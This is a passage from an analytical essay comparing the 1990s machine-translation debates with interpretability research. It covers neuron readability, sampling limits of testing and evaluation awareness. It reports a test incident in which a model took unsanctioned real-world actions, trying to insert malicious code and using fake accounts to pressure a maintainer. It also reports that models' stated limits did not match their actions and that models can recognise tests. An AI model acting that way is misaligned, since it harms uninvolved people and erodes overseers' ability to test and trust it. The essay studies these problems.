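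Tools that convert a model's internal activity into text are central to the new plan, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

With 2027 less than a month away, this falls well short of reliably detecting most problems in a model. It doesn't refute Amodei, who allowed five to ten years for a true scan and whose target never required a full explanation. But using the tools for everyday monitoring makes his warning about hidden exams harder to follow. If developers repeatedly retrain a model to remove the faults a monitor flags, they may select for models whose faults it can't detect.

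### Single neurons reconsidered

While Anthropic's team was giving up on a full account, other researchers reported that the parts of a network were easier to read than previously thought. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread that evidence.

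The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. He attributes many other odd combinations to how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of what the neuron detected would think the items were unrelated.

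Estimates of how interpretable neurons are have risen sharply since 2023. That year, Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it. In another 2023 project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. He has since made a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

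Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job, since a generous judge can connect almost any two things. The results also depend on which parts of a model one examines and how strictly. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights had made dense models look almost unreadable.

Others have found some support for his view with different methods. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that it is possible to describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. In one of its experiments, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights this experiment and points out that nobody outside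 the leading companies knows whether the result holds for their unpublished designs.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Judged this way, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

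*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also compared neurons with trained tools, as *AxBench* had done with sparse autoencoders. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Like sparse autoencoders, neurons have not beaten the best simple baselines for detection, but anyone with the model's weights can use them without labels or a second network.

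Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because people can know the main function of each neuron without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Systran's maintainers could likewise read the dictionary entries and still not know why a sentence had been mistranslated.

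## Where the two debates match and differ

The rationalists of 1992 wanted to replace translation programs like IBM's with ones that people had written and could read. Few interpretability researchers want to replace existing models. Researchers who build sparse and concept-based models come closest, but OpenAI's group suggests using its sparse models to study ordinary ones. Most of the field accepts trained networks and tries to find out how they work, much as linguists study languages that nobody designed.

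| Argument in 1992 | Outcome in translation | Form today | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: without hand-written knowledge of meaning, a program will stop improving | Wrong: networks learned enough from text | Opaque models will become too capable to leave unexamined | No, the worry has reversed |
| Science: a method that nobody can explain is witch-doctoring | The method won without a full explanation | Researchers should find out how networks work | Yes |
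| Repair: people can correct only what they can read | Developers used data, constraints and retraining | To remove harmful behaviour, developers must find its cause | Mostly |
| Reasons: users need to know why the program made its choices | Users managed without, but nobody tested whether reasons would have helped | People should get explanations of decisions that affect them | For some uses |
| Evaluation: nobody can judge a program they do not comprehend | Wrong: comparing translations was enough | Tests cannot establish how a model will behave in use | Partly |

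Wilks expected programs without representations of meaning to stay mediocre. Amodei wants to look inside models because he expects them to become extremely capable. If opaque models stopped improving tomorrow, that would weaken Amodei's case, whereas a halt in the 1990s would have proved Wilks right. Sceptics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott now propose a different limit, on how much of a large network a person can understand, and the success of neural translation is not evidence against it.

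The scientific argument has changed least. Wilks asked IBM's group why their program got about half its sentences right, and they never had a complete answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" for a similar reason. Researchers know every weight exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet they still have to study a network by observing it. In 1992 the people who wanted an explanation had rival theories to defend, while today they often work for the companies that build the models. Their curiosity is a good reason to do research, but a system can be reliable even if nobody can explain it.

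Anthropic's experience with repairing models resembles that of translation developers. After a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic searched the model's training but could not identify a single root cause of its biased reasoning. Such reasoning had still become less common across the company's models over time, perhaps because of changes to the training environments. Changing the environments is close to what Wilks dismissed as providing more data, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows which situations the improvement covers. This weakness matters more for a model that acts by itself, because the model may do damage before anyone reads what it did.

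Reasons matter more for some decisions than they did for translation. Readers of a translation mostly want the text, and a reason at most helps them check it. Someone refused a loan may want to challenge the refusal, which is hard without knowing the grounds. Language models can also give reasons on request, which Candide could not do, but a fluent reason may not describe how the model reached its answer.

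### Translations, proofs and conduct

Kaplan's answer to Hirst was to compare behaviour, which works best when people can check each output without examining the program. Someone who knows both languages can check a translation this way using only the two texts, though it takes time and two such people may disagree. The program's later behaviour also doesn't affect the quality of a translation it has already produced.

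A proof is even easier to separate from its source. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes work that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody had to understand the model or, strictly speaking, even the proof to know that the hypothesis was false. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had imagined a proof that is just a very long series of characters for Lean to check. But researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, presumably because they wanted to know why the hypothesis was false.

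Even after a proof has been checked, people still have to make sure that it proves what they think it does. The Next Web reports that the material OpenAI published narrowed its claim in ways that the announcement had not. Someone who read the announcement could therefore have thought the proof established more than it did.

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, is much harder to check. People can inspect what it has done, but they need to know what it will do in situations that have not yet arisen, and they can only take samples. If an agent misbehaves in a share *p* of its tasks, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal nothing is

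(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an incident. If it handled a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times daily.

A test in July 2026 showed how easily a small sample can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, someone who ran the test five times would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating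 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

Asking a model about its behaviour can mislead a tester. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compared the model's answers with its actions. They resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, this time with every tool simulated, and added pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every replay. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. A tester who relied on interviews would have concluded that these models knew the limits and would respect them.

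### Models that recognise a test

The sampling formula assumes that tests resemble real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a record from a test as more test-like than one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

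This affected UK AISI's investigation too. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Anthropic models, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Behaviour in the test alone can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same improvement.

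Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. In one experiment, editing a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, which used openly available reasoning models, such edits had little or no effect. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often they recognise one.

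Testers can sometimes avoid the problem with more realistic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real deployment. They would have to check this again for each new model, since newer models are better at telling the difference.

Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in July, when it treated real people as characters in a simulation, often on poor grounds. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants also have these files. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss misbehaviour in a test because the model correctly noted that nothing was real. The incident is a good reason to agree, because a model can also believe this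 when it is wrong.

### Hirst's question again

Hirst asked how anyone could tell that an immensely complicated program had succeeded without understanding it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls recognition of tests "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It mentions an outside evaluator that had seen the model's behaviour but declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

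Kaplan's reply assumed that a program behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Nobody in Montreal needed to state this assumption, because Candide could not detect that ARPA's raters would read its output. Without the assumption, Hirst's question regains some of its force, but that does not mean an evaluator must understand the whole program. It may be enough to know whether the model treats its situation as a test and what it would do if it did not.

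Internal tools can help with both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Lindsey's team had used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

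These tools can fail too. The probes scored above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used, so the weakest may have put almost three pairs in ten in the wrong order. A probe learns from texts labelled as tests or real use, and it may pick up some other difference between them. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they simply asked models to judge conversations from real use. About 11% of the variation in the scores depended on which model had produced the conversation. *A Model Organism* cites a study in which adjusting models' internal activity had effects on safety-related behaviour that differed in size and even direction between models.

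Reading a model's written reasoning can also fail to reveal problems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in an earlier incident, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

To find out whether an internal tool works, researchers have to try it on cases where the answer is known, such as a model with a planted flaw. This applies Kaplan's method to the tool instead of the model, so looking inside a model does not remove the need for testing. Internal tools add evidence that may be wrong for different reasons than behavioural tests, which is useful as long as the model has not learned to defeat both. Some protection requires neither kind of evidence. For instance, UK AISI has been securing its test environments so that a model could not cause harm even if it tried.

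### Lessons from the first large language models

Saphra and colleagues compare today's research with the statistical period of translation, but are not concerned with whether people can understand the systems. They wrote for language researchers who feared that ChatGPT had left them nothing to do. Translation researchers had a similar fear in 2005, when Google showed how much its system improved with far more text than anyone else could process.

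That advantage did not last. By 2013, an academic group with modest hardware had convincingly won the annual competition's task of translating into English, largely thanks to efficient new software. If this happens again, outside researchers will eventually be able to build and examine models like today's best ones, though the companies will presumably have better models by then.

Saphra and colleagues' second lesson is that evaluation limits progress. A good measure can also serve as a training target, but as systems improve, their remaining errors become subtler and harder to measure. Asking people does not solve this, because their judgments are also flawed. When judges compared translations in pairs, their preferences often failed to produce a consistent ranking, and people who give a single overall rating tend to put fluency above accuracy. People's judgments of explanations are probably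 flawed too. In the experiment on sharing Covid-19 advice, participants found a language model's assessments as helpful as other aids, even though the assessments misled them more often. Saphra and colleagues recommend measuring performance on concrete tasks, such as how many corrections a translator has to make.

Their last lesson is that progress is not continuous. Researchers put a neural language model into a statistical translation system in 2006, but the idea attracted little interest for almost a decade before neural systems took over within a few years. For much of that decade, work on syntax had seemed at least as promising, so someone choosing between the two in 2009 would have had little evidence for the right choice. This supports Leo Gao's wish to continue the ambitious kind of interpretability, but it would support almost any unproven research programme equally well.

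The comparison has limits. The translation researchers wanted better output, so a method that did not improve it had failed, but interpretability can succeed without making a model more capable. Saphra and colleagues list interpretability among the areas that become more relevant as models improve, and they warn that history does not always repeat itself.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether people could understand an advanced model. They imagine one set of concepts that a machine can use and another that people can understand. People can learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good explanation. Others might be "alien concepts", which affect what the model does but no person could understand. If a model relied heavily on these, interpretability would have little chance of explaining it.

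In its strong form, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, given plenty of time, notes and other aids. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They model the idea on the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless some version of the principle is true, but they say that they offer no arguments for its truth.

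Translation systems show little sign of alien concepts. Researchers have found features for smallness and neurons for tense, though they were looking for familiar things and could have missed others. The obstacle to understanding statistical systems was the number of rules they learned. Most of the rules were readable one by one, but there were far too many to remember. So strong optimism could be true and still not help someone who has to decide next week whether to release a model.

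A tool could also be useful even if the principle were false. To find out whether a model has recognised a test, an auditor needs to read that one concept, and it would not matter much if most of the others were alien. The principle seems necessary for explaining a whole model, but much less so for the narrower work that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now favour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that people usually deal with systems that combine a model with tools, memory or other models, so explaining the model may not explain the system. In the Mythos 5 replays, for example, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that already contained the 16 additions and added an explicit instruction not to attack. Attacks fell from every replay to three in 25, although the model's weights were the same.

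### Advice for interpretability research

Translation history suggests that researchers should name a task before building a tool. One theoretical reason, given by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing safety takes much more precision than roughly adjusting a model's behaviour. But researchers sometimes make useful discoveries before they know what task those discoveries will serve. Potts mentions induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue patterns seen earlier in the text. Researchers found them while studying how small Transformers work, and the discovery later helped others design better models of a different type. Naming a task can also make success too easy. Church and Hovy, whom Mitchell quotes, thought a well-chosen application was "likely to make the system look good". It seems reasonable to let researchers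 explore without a task, but to expect one, preferably chosen by somebody else, before believing that their tool is useful.

Comparison with simple baselines would have saved months of work on sparse autoencoders. But a strict rule of dropping any method that loses to a baseline would have ended statistical translation in 1994, when Candide was still behind the best commercial system. It would also have ended work on syntactic systems shortly before they caught up with phrase-based ones. Baselines help in choosing a method to use now, but they are a poor guide to which method will eventually be best. The baseline also has to suit the task. A probe trained on labelled examples can't search for a flaw that nobody has thought of, so a suitable baseline for that task is an auditor working without the new tool.

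Understanding a system can help people design tests for it, as linguists' knowledge of French did for neural translators and knowledge of the bracket circuit did for OpenAI's small models. But people who understood phrase-based systems well had little reason to test whether a translation system would produce fluent sentences about friendly hotel staff that were unrelated to the source text. Tests based on what researchers know tend to miss what is new about a system, so researchers also need to sample ordinary use. Failures are also a good source of tests. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was, without first having to explain what had happened inside the model.

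An explanation should predict something or help repair something, but success at either can mislead, as Drori's circuit for a nonsense task showed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that matches a model's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. Predictions are most informative where two explanations disagree, as with the sentences about two men that exposed flaws in Drori's pronoun circuits. Repairs also need care, because a part that researchers can use to fix one fault, such as Bau and colleagues' tense neurons, may have other functions.

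Finally, researchers should measure whether a tool improves people's decisions about when to rely on a model. Early evaluators of translation had reasons to leave people out. Mitchell reports one from George Doddington, who ran ARPA's translation programme and said that a human in the loop "tends to dull sensitivity" to the algorithms. Leaving people out made sense for comparing algorithms, but it could not show whether anyone would use the output wisely. The measure should also give more weight to errors that could do more harm, because quality estimates raised physicians' average score but did little to stop some of the most dangerous translations. For many interpretability tools, the user is an auditor rather than a member of the public. The equivalent experiment is to give only some auditors the tool, then count the serious flaws each group finds and the false alarms it raises.
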